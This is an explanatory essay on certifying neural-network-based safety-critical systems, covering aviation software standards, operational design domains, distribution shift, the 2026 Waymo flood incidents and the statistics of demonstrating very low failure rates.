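# Certifying AI systems for rare and unlisted conditions, with records that can be audited

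## What certification asks for and why unfamiliar conditions are the hard part

Certification is a formal decision that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. The company that wants the certificate is the applicant, and the authority grants or refuses it. In civil aviation, for example, the authority may be the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). An assessor, who works for the authority or for an outside body it accepts, examines the evidence. Aircraft, trains and medical devices have been certified this way for decades. Companies now also seek certification for systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI), usually a neural network trained on data. These systems tend to work well in conditions that are common in their data, but the authority also has to decide about other conditions, including some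 so rare that test data hardly contain them and some that nobody thought to list.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test cases that a system gets right. It is useful for comparing systems but gives little information about any particular place of use. A certificate applies to named conditions, and the applicant has to back it with evidence. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA expects proof of "completeness", which an average score cannot provide. Completeness means that the applicant has verified the system across all relevant operating conditions and left no safety gap between them. According to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, a trade-press article in Military & Aerospace Electronics, engineers must not only achieve accuracy but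 also establish a model's limits and show that those limits create no unacceptable risk.

### How conventional aircraft software earns approval

The usual route for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. The law does not require its use, and the FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. An applicant who uses it should satisfy every objective for the software's level, submit specified records and make the rest of the development data available on request. The level depends on the harm a failure could do, from A (loss of the aircraft) down to D (minor effects).

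Engineers write high-level requirements for the software, refine them into low-level requirements, and write code to implement those. They record which code implements which requirement, and they test each requirement with both normal and abnormal inputs. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that this is not enough, because tests based on the requirements may never exercise behaviour that no requirement mentions, such as a forgotten branch in the code. So the applicant also measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. If some code has not been exercised, engineers look for the cause, which may be a missing requirement, a missing test, or code that should not be there. Tests written from the code itself just to raise the coverage figure do not count.

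The tutorial covers the previous version, DO-178B, but DO-178C kept its three grades of structural coverage. At levels A to C, the tests must run every statement. At levels A and B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

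For example, an alarm might be designed to sound if the left sensor (A) or the right sensor (B) reports smoke. Three tests achieve MC/DC for this decision: smoke at the left sensor only, at the right sensor only, and at neither. The first and third tests differ only in A, and the alarm changes, so A independently affects the outcome. The second and third show the same for B. A weaker pair of tests, smoke at both sensors and at neither, also takes each sensor and the alarm through both values, but it would pass even if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or". For a decision with n inputs, MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten inputs, that is at least 11 tests compared with 1,024.

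### What breaks when the behaviour comes from data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. The program that runs the finished network is ordinary software, and an applicant can take it through DO-178C. But the weights, rather than this program, determine almost everything the system does.

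Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why requirements, traceability and structural coverage work less well for neural networks than for ordinary code. Nobody can write out, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like, so examples partly replace written requirements. Traceability suffers because people cannot read the weights, and no identifiable group of them implements "detect pedestrians". Structural coverage loses its value because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage. An unrequested function in ordinary code may show up as a line that no test has run, but in a network it shares its weights with the wanted behaviour, so there is no such line to find.

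*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a loss of determinism and quotes CoDANN II, an EASA study of neural networks, which says that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." The quotation is right, but a network with frozen weights and ordinary deterministic arithmetic still gives the same output for the same input every time, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that such outputs are not random. The reason for expecting a good output is statistical, because it rests on the network having done well on similar examples. But Hayhurst and colleagues note that the usual statistical methods of quality control, which work for physical devices, do not apply to software, and that aviation relies on structural coverage partly for this reason. For a network, the applicant loses the coverage measure and has to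 rely on statistics.

How much of the required evidence is lost by using a neural network depends on the assurance level. At level D the loss is relatively small, because the applicant must show test coverage of the high-level requirements but no structural coverage. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have fitted selected applications, such as reading runway signs, into conventional assurance up to level C, but finds standard verification methods insufficient above that level.

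### When use differs from training

If the case for a network rests on its examples, it matters where the examples came from. The training distribution is the range of cases behind the training data, together with how often each occurs. Write x for an input, such as a camera image, and y for the correct label, such as "cyclist". The distribution gives a probability to each pair, and one can split it in two ways:

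P(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training or test data and those of the data the system meets in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes types of shift by which factor changes.

- Changed inputs (covariate shift): p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. A developer trains a vision model on daytime images and an operator runs it at night. A worn camera mounting that blurs the picture can do the same.
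- Changed frequencies (label shift): p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. A car moves from a city with few cyclists to one with many, though each cyclist looks much as before.
- Changed meaning (concept shift): p(x) stays the same while p(y | x) changes. A city changes its traffic rules, and a lane marking that used to admit cars now reserves the lane for buses.
- New classes: a label turns up that the training data did not contain, as when electric scooters arrive on streets where earlier models had learned only bicycles and motorcycles.

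Hodge and colleagues treat new classes as a form of label shift. It seems better to separate the two, because a model with no output for "scooter" cannot label a scooter correctly, even with a perfect correction for class frequencies.

Even a simple change in the mix of inputs can raise a system's error rate far above the rate measured in testing. Suppose a detector makes errors on 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night images, and 2% of the test images were taken at night. Its overall error rate on the test is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.2%. In a service that runs half its hours after dark, the same detector is wrong on about 2.55% of images, nearly thirteen times as many. A test of 1,000 images would give little warning of this, because it would include only 20 night images, with one expected error among them.

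An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the data the model learned from. It is outside the operational design domain (ODD) when it falls outside the applicant's written description of the conditions in which the system should work. People often confuse the two. The examples below involve a traffic-sign reader in a car for the European market, and the two OOD examples come from Hodge and colleagues.

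| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | A common stop sign, in daylight, in a country that the ODD includes | The same stop sign in a country that the ODD leaves out |
| OOD | A rare European sign with only a few training images | A Chinese traffic sign |

The rare European sign is the hard case for an authority because the certificate covers it, but the data provide little evidence that the system will give the right output. If the car meets the Chinese sign, it should not be driving itself in the first place. A detector that compares images with the training data is unlikely to flag a familiar sign in the wrong country, so the car needs some other signal, such as its position on a map. Hodge and colleagues describe noticing a departure from the ODD as the job of OOD detection, but OOD detection can't be relied on to notice this one.

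### Hazards that nobody has found yet

Carmakers use a further division, based on what engineers know. ISO 21448, from the international standards body ISO (2022), covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, an automatic braking system may mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brake on the motorway, or a system may be unable to process an uncommon sign because its specification omits it. ISO calls a circumstance that causes such behaviour a triggering condition, and says these concerns apply in particular to functions that use machine learning.

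The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Area 1 is known and safe, area 2 is known and hazardous, area 3 is unknown and hazardous, and area 4 is unknown and safe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) shows how a scenario moves between areas. Its software builds layouts in a simulator, such as ones with clutter or narrow passages, and runs a navigation system through them. When a layout makes the system breach a safety boundary, the software has found an area 3 scenario. Engineers can then treat it as area 2, and it reaches area 1 once they have dealt with the hazard and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable.

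Finding a hazardous scenario removes it from area 3 but doesn't show how many remain, so a manufacturer cannot clear area 3 by listing scenarios. According to the summary of the standard by Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the manufacturer must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets a criterion set beforehand. The recommended methods include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. Betschinske and colleagues examined the known ways of reducing that driving and found none that could fully replace it. The manufacturer must also look for hazards outside the ODD, since a driver may well switch the system on there.

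### A closed input space and an open one

How hard this is for an applicant depends heavily on the system. A neural collision-avoidance adviser, which recommends a manoeuvre to a pilot when another aircraft comes too close, is close to the most favourable case. It is modelled on ACAS X, the planned successor to today's airborne collision-warning system. ACAS X selects its advice from a precomputed table. According to Christensen and colleagues, the raw table needs hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce simplified versions of the table.

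The vertical version, VCAS, has five inputs: the other aircraft's relative altitude (up to 8,000 feet above or below), the vertical speed of each aircraft (up to 100 feet per second, climbing or descending), the time to closest approach (0 to 40 seconds) and the previous advisory (one of nine). Divided into steps, these ranges form a grid of about 36 million points, and the table gives the right answer at each point. The horizontal version, HCAS, recommends turns, and its grid has about 2.2 million points.

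Christensen and colleagues can therefore require a correct output at every grid point, where most developers must settle for an accuracy target. Agreement of 97% would leave about 65,000 wrong answers in the horizontal version alone, and they store the correct advice for such points in a small supplementary table. They also train and test on the same complete set of points. This is normally a serious mistake, but here there are no other grid points to generalise to, so none is OOD and, after the check, none is unknown.

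However, the space is closed only for those inputs, and the check does not directly cover values between grid points. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) limits the ODD to the networks' immediate inputs, whereas a traditional ODD would also include scenery and environmental conditions. The adviser's intended use also assumes that every other aircraft carries equipment that broadcasts its position, and a nearby aircraft that isn't broadcasting may never become an input.

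A robotaxi, a driverless car that carries passengers through a city, has no comparable grid. It is level 4 on the ISO scale, which means that the system does all the driving and handles its own fallback within a limited ODD. Its inputs come from cameras and other sensors. The number of possible million-pixel colour images, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than seven million digits, so no table holds the right action for each image. The applicant can limit the streets, speed and weather. Within those limits, a sofa may still fall off a van, and all four kinds of shift can still occur.

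## Writing down the conditions the certificate covers

Nobody can list every image a robotaxi's cameras may take, so the applicant describes the conditions in which the car will drive, and the authority judges the tests against that description. If the description omits a condition, the tests will probably omit it too.

EASA sets out a procedure for writing such a description in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper is provisional, and EASA proposes more detailed specifications in a later Notice of Proposed Amendment, which responds to the European Union's AI Act. The concept paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not yet systems that act unsupervised. A robotaxi is outside its scope because it is not an aircraft and drives unsupervised, but the steps of the procedure also apply well to robotaxis.

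### From the concept of operations to the ODD

The applicant starts with a concept of operations, which describes from the users' point of view how people will use the system. It covers who the users are, which tasks they keep, which tasks the system takes over, and typical scenarios. EASA wants the scenarios to include cases where the system does not perform as it should.

The applicant then defines the operational domain (OD), the set of conditions in which the whole system should work. Aircraft makers already do something similar, because the rules for large aeroplanes require them to identify operating and environmental conditions. EASA asks for a more formal version, partly because the applicant will use it to decide what data to collect.

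The next step is to define the operational design domain (ODD), a term that industries use differently. Carmakers use it for the conditions of the whole vehicle. EASA uses it only for those of the learned component, and calls the whole system's conditions the operational domain (OD). For each ODD parameter, the applicant gives a range and the distribution of values within it, and traces the parameter to its counterpart in the OD, if there is one.

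EASA's example is a landing aid by the company Daedalean. A neural network finds the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft's nose, and a display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path. The OD parameters include altitude, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The ODD adds the brightness and contrast of the image, which affect the network but which a pilot would not mention when describing a flight.

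The ODD ranges may be narrower than the OD ranges if the network performs well enough in only part of the OD. Another part of the system then has to cover the rest of the OD. Occasionally an ODD range is wider than the OD range, because training on a wider range improves the network. The range of one parameter can also depend on the value of another.

Finally, specialists review whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete, so the completeness of the ODD depends largely on expert judgement. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA gives only limited guidance on how to derive an ODD for the learned part from assumptions about the whole system.

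### A sample for a robotaxi

The sample below is for a robotaxi that serves one city. Its learned component is a neural network that detects obstacles and standing water in camera images. The figures are invented.

| Parameter | Whole car (OD) | Camera network (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped city streets, no freeways | Same |
| Speed | Up to 40 mph | Up to 45 mph |
| Light | Day and night | At least 5 lux at the road surface |
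| Rain | Up to 10 mm per hour | Up to 8 mm per hour |
| Standing water | Up to 10 cm deep | Visible from at least the stopping distance |
| Lens | No entry | At most 5% obscured |

When rain falls at 8 to 10 mm per hour, the car is inside its OD but the network is outside its ODD, so the car would need radar or another sensor to make up for the cameras.

The row on standing water hides a dependency. A car that travels at speed v, reacts after a delay t and brakes at a constant rate a needs this distance to stop:

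d = v · t + v² / (2a)

At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), with a half-second delay before braking, the car needs about 36 metres to stop on a dry road with braking at 6 m/s², and about 49 metres on a wet road with braking at 4 m/s². If spray in heavy rain hides the water until the car is 30 metres away, the car can safely do only about 30 mph. The applicant therefore has to add a rule that lowers the top speed in heavy rain. Without it, the table would allow 40 mph in a downpour, because each value is within its own range.

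### Conditions that hazard analysis adds

A table like this one lists only the conditions that engineers thought to describe. Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works back to the conditions that could cause it. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Engineers first name the losses and hazards, such as a car entering water it cannot cross. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands and what feedback they get. In a robotaxi service, the driving software commands the brakes, and staff in a control room can close areas to the cars. For each command, the engineers ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, lasts too long, or ends too soon. For the command "stop before the water", the car might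 not brake at all, or it might brake and then roll on.

In the last step, they look for causes. The network may mistake still water for wet asphalt. A blocked drain may flood a street an hour after the rain stops, when the table's rain parameter is zero. A flood alert may reach the control room after the water has reached the road. The sample ODD includes neither blocked drains nor delayed alerts.

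The triggering conditions of ISO 21448 are another kind of entry. To find them, engineers take a known weakness of the design and ask which scenes would expose it. If a camera network estimates depth poorly when water reflects the sky, a puddle under a bright sky is a triggering condition for that network. It may not be one for a car that measures the road surface by radar. Because these entries depend on the design, engineers have to revisit them when the design changes.

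Neither method gives engineers a way to know when they have found everything. STPA depends on the control diagram, so engineers can easily miss a cause that involves something outside it.

### Deriving the conditions from data

An applicant with plenty of operating records can also work from those. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point in a space with one axis per parameter. Around each point they place a smooth bump, αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the N bumps into one score:

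α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

A condition belongs to the operational design domain (ODD) if its score reaches a threshold. Each record contributes to the scores of nearby conditions through a bump, which is wide where records lie close together and narrow where the record is isolated. If two records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others contribute nothing, the score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Engineers can also supply conditions that they know to be outside the ODD, and the algorithm then shrinks the bumps responsible until the scores of those conditions are below a chosen limit. The engineers set the threshold using records held back for the purpose. They might choose it so that at most 10% of future conditions that belong to the ODD are wrongly excluded, provided that those conditions come from the same source as the records.

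The researchers tested the method on the collision-avoidance adviser because its true ODD is known. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical version and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test conditions that the derived ODD admitted belonged to the true one. But with the 10% setting, the derived ODD admitted only about 59% of the valid test conditions in the vertical version and 46% in the horizontal one. The records do not cover large parts of the true ODD, and the 10% guarantee does not apply to conditions unlike those in the records.

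They also compared the method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points. The researchers removed one region from the vertical version's data, then tested both methods on points from that region. The hull wrongly admitted 55% of these points, and the new method admitted 4%. The new method's rate fell to about 0.6% when the researchers supplied the region's points as known exclusions.

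These mistakes are mostly on the cautious side, which is what an authority would want. However, as Christensen and colleagues point out, the method finds where data are dense, not where the system is safe. A dangerous condition that is common in the records stays in the ODD unless someone labels it. They have not tested the method on mislabelled records or on a shift between development and use. Perhaps the most important limit is that the axes are the parameters somebody chose to record. If the logs have no entry for blocked drains, the derived ODD won't have one either. The method seems most useful for ranges and dependencies, which experts find hard to write down when they involve something like weather.

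### Why a list for an open environment stays incomplete

There is an argument that no such method could ever finish the list for an open environment such as a city. Its premises are:

1. A complete list names every variable that could make the system behave unsafely, together with its safe range.
2. In an open environment, there is no limit to the number of such variables.
3. Some of them are unknown when the applicant writes the list.
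4. General rules cannot replace the list, because every rule has exceptions and nobody can state them all.

It follows that no list an applicant can write is complete.

The premise about exceptions comes from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who called it the qualification problem. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy takes the rule that a person can cross a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars, and the oars must be unbroken and fit the rowlocks. However many requirements the rule lists, someone can think of another. Traffic rules have the same problem. A robotaxi should follow a police officer's hand signals, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a Waymo robotaxi followed an officer's directions and something then hid the officer from view. Probably no one would have written that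 exception into a rule beforehand.

McCarthy's remedy was to let a reasoning system assume that nothing is abnormal unless the known facts imply otherwise. The system can then act without checking every possible exception, but it may have to withdraw a conclusion when a new fact arrives. This method is sensible for planning a trip, but it does not give a certifying authority the assurance that the list of conditions was supposed to provide.

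Nobody can give an example of a variable that is still unknown, so that premise rests on past surprises. EASA allows for such variables in its definition of a "novelty", which is an input that lies inside the ODD as written but that the applicant would have placed outside it if the ODD had included a missing parameter.

The premise that there is no limit to the variables is the easiest to attack, because an applicant can group conditions by their effect and complete the list with an entry for "everything else". For example, "any object in the lane more than 10 cm high" covers both the sofa that fell off a van and a mattress. But entries this broad are hard to test, since the network may detect the sofa and miss the mattress, so testing a few members gives little evidence about the others. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one usually drawn from it, which is that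 in an open environment no list is both complete and fine enough for a few tests to represent each entry.

The argument fails for the collision-avoidance adviser. Engineers know every variable that its network receives, and the colour of the other aircraft cannot change the output. The rule that the output must match the table at every grid point has no unstated exceptions. The adviser's advantage over the landing aid is that engineers can check every grid point against a known answer. Its finite input space does not explain the difference, because the landing aid's camera can also produce only a finite number of images.

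### Models that agree on the tests and differ elsewhere

Even for conditions on the list, the tests may not determine what the network will do. A training procedure can usually produce many different networks that fit the data equally well, and which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that affects things like the starting weights. The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test set, but their scores varied much more on images with certain kinds of added distortion, such as pixelation. The researchers also found that networks that grade retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease performed alike on familiar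 camera types but differed on one that was absent from the training data.

Two networks that detect floods could be trained and tested on photographs in which every flood came with rain. One might learn to respond to the flat, reflecting surface and the other to rain on the lens, and both would get the same score. If a water main then burst on a dry day, only the first would detect the water. Dry weather and standing water are both within the sample ODD, but no test combined them, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each new parameter. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to a water main break.

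Underspecification also matters after approval. If a developer retrains a network on the same data and it gets the same test score, the new network may still behave differently in untested conditions, so the matching score is not enough to extend the certificate to it.

### The flooded roads of 2026

Waymo's trouble with floods is a good test of these ideas, though it doesn't involve a failed certificate. Carmakers in the United States declare that their own vehicles meet federal standards, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had not approved an ODD in advance.

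On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026), which draws on the San Antonio Express-News, adds that the water swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. The same article reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the city on 4 April, before the chronology in Waymo's filing begins on 20 April.

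That day, Waymo narrowed what it calls the approved scope of operation. It used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. On 24 April its safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 driving systems. NHTSA noted in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy, and it required an amended report.

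Flooding is a known condition, and this car detected the water but failed to respond correctly. Waymo wrote that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop". Adding "flooded road" to a list of conditions would not have helped unless the list also stated what the car must do there. The filing gives no cause, so outsiders cannot tell whether engineers had overlooked the combination of deep water and a faster road or had judged slowing down to be enough.

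A month later, the interim fix failed in Atlanta. On 20 May, an empty Waymo got stuck in a sudden downpour. Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before its own triggers could take effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. AJC describes a passenger whose car got stuck three times on one journey that day. By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that flooding caused problems again on 18 November, when several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets.

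### What an authority can ask for instead

If the list cannot be complete, the authority can shrink the domain until the list is good enough. Waymo did this in April when it barred its cars from places where flooding was likely, but in Atlanta it learned that flooding was likely only after the street was under water. A limit on the domain works if the operator can check it in time. After a series of incidents in construction zones, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026, and the company stopped using freeways across the country. That limit is easy to enforce because freeways are marked on maps, but it removes a large part of the service and does not protect the cars from a burst water main on a city street.

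Alternatively, the authority could require an outcome, such as that the car never enter water it cannot cross, whatever the source of the water. The event of 20 April would then be a breach even if nobody had listed deep water on a 40 mph road. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, includes a duty of this kind. It requires that the system not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An outcome rule applies even in conditions nobody listed, but the evidence can still have gaps because the assessor needs a list to choose the circumstances in which to test the car.

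The words "reasonably foreseeable" in that regulation also limit what an applicant must list. The EU's AI Act uses the same words when it requires providers of high-risk systems to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks. EASA speaks of "foreseeable conditions" and defines them as the full environment in which the designers assume the system will operate, including emergencies. This is somewhat circular, since an applicant who assumes less has less to foresee. A test of what a competent engineer could have anticipated would be stricter. Such an engineer could easily have anticipated flooding in San Antonio, especially after 4 April, so the limit would not have excused Waymo. An applicant can fulfil this limited duty, unlike a duty to list everything. But the limit settles who is to blame without reducing the danger to passengers from a flood that nobody could have foreseen.

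Monitoring then has to cover the remaining conditions, both in the car, which must detect that it is leaving its ODD, and across the fleet after approval. On 20 April the car detected the water but did not respond safely, so monitoring helps only if a safe response follows. Across the fleet, sixteen days passed between the first reported San Antonio incident and the new restrictions. Both San Antonio cars were empty, but fleet monitoring generally reveals a missing condition only after a car has encountered it.

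Stefani and colleagues report that EASA expects completeness, which can be taken literally for the collision-avoidance adviser. For a robotaxi, it can reasonably mean only that the applicant has covered the listed parameters, searched for missing ones through hazard analysis and records, and stated what the car must do in each condition. Some risk from unlisted conditions will remain, and the authority must decide how much is tolerable and how much failure-free driving would show that the risk is that low.

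## Working out how much testing a failure rate needs

An authority usually states the risk it will tolerate as a rate, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The applicant then has to show that the system fails no more often than that. The simplest evidence is a long test without a failure, and a short calculation gives the required length.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, where a trial may be a mile, an hour or a single use. Suppose also that the trials are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the odds in another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An applicant who has seen n clean trials wants to know how large p could still be. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out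 satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the system fails once during the test, the 3 in the 95% bound becomes 4.7, so the applicant needs nearly 60% more testing to support the same bound.

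The 95% means that a system worse than the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. People often misread it as a 95% chance that this particular system is better than the bound, but that chance also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

For civil airliners, the usual requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the system is only one of many on board. By the rule of three, the applicant would need 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate this rate, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would take only 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100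 test rigs running day and night could complete in about four months.

Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for driverless cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 mph. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries needs only about 4 million miles without one.

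A real fleet will probably have some fatal crashes, and estimating its death rate to within 20% takes much more driving. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough for 96 deaths at the human rate, and that their hundred cars would need 400 years to drive them. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the 400 years "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14. This is a fair objection to the number of years, but a company needs permission before it can put 100,000 cars on the road, so most of those miles would come too late to inform that decision.

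### Why debugging does not close the gap

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts from a stricter requirement of at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once per 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

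They then examined whether debugging could shorten the test. Engineers normally run a program until it fails, fix the fault and continue testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the improvement and extrapolates it. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued exactly, a flight program that handles ten inputs a second would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

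Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day in service, and engineers can test ten inputs a second, the test takes about 1.3 years. This might work for an emergency shutdown system that rarely has to act, but a flight control system already handles ten or more inputs a second in service.

Debugging also gives diminishing returns. In failure data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from tests of a command and control system, total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later fixes remove rarer ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix may also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much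 harm a bad fix can do.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t hours without failure, that person should give the system this chance of surviving a further s hours:

t / (t + s)

After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, a system therefore has an even chance of running another thousand without one, and about a 0.1% chance of running a million. An assessor can be confident in a very low failure rate after a test of practical length only if they were nearly as confident before it.

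Other kinds of evidence can supply only some of that confidence. For example, a company may argue that its development method has always worked. If all of its last ten products met their targets, and the assessor had no prior opinion of the method, the chance that the next product will meet its target is 11/12. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of missing it is far too high to support a claim of 10⁻⁹.

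A company may also build two versions of the software and count on one to work when the other fails. Experiments found that the second version helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. With independent failures, two versions that each failed once in 100,000 uses would fail together once in 10 billion. But separate teams make similar mistakes, and an input that is hard for one version is usually harder than average for the other. Two networks trained on the same images would probably share many of their hard cases.

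Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected the idea that they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but the uncertainty then lies in the simulator and in whatever judges the answers. They described the aviation standard, in terms some people called a caricature, as requiring a very low failure probability but accepting an insufficient certification method because nobody can prove that probability. This gap between requirement and evidence matters more for a neural network, because structural coverage does not help there and no practical test can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ statistically.

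### What earlier evidence can add

Most companies would know something about a car's safety before putting it on the road. Bayesian inference, which updates a stated degree of belief as data arrive, lets an assessor count what was known before the test. But it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. If the assessor fills the gaps with a convenient curve, the curve may influence the result more than the test does.

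Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method uses the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the RAND problem. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers and has no firm opinion about the other 10%. The method assigns that 10% to death rates just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect by testing.

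The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The assessor starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car and needs 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. A car 100 times safer than human drivers would almost certainly complete n miles without a death, while a car at the human rate p would do so with probability of about e⁻ᵖⁿ. The clean record therefore multiplies the odds by about eᵖⁿ:

19 = 9 · eᵖⁿ, so n = ln(19/9) / p ≈ 0.75 / p

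If p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, n rises to 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure.

The saving comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence, since the driving only raises it to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. This seems reasonable for the failures it can catch. But Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong. An authority should therefore ask how often earlier claims of 90% confidence, based on similar evidence, turned out to be right.

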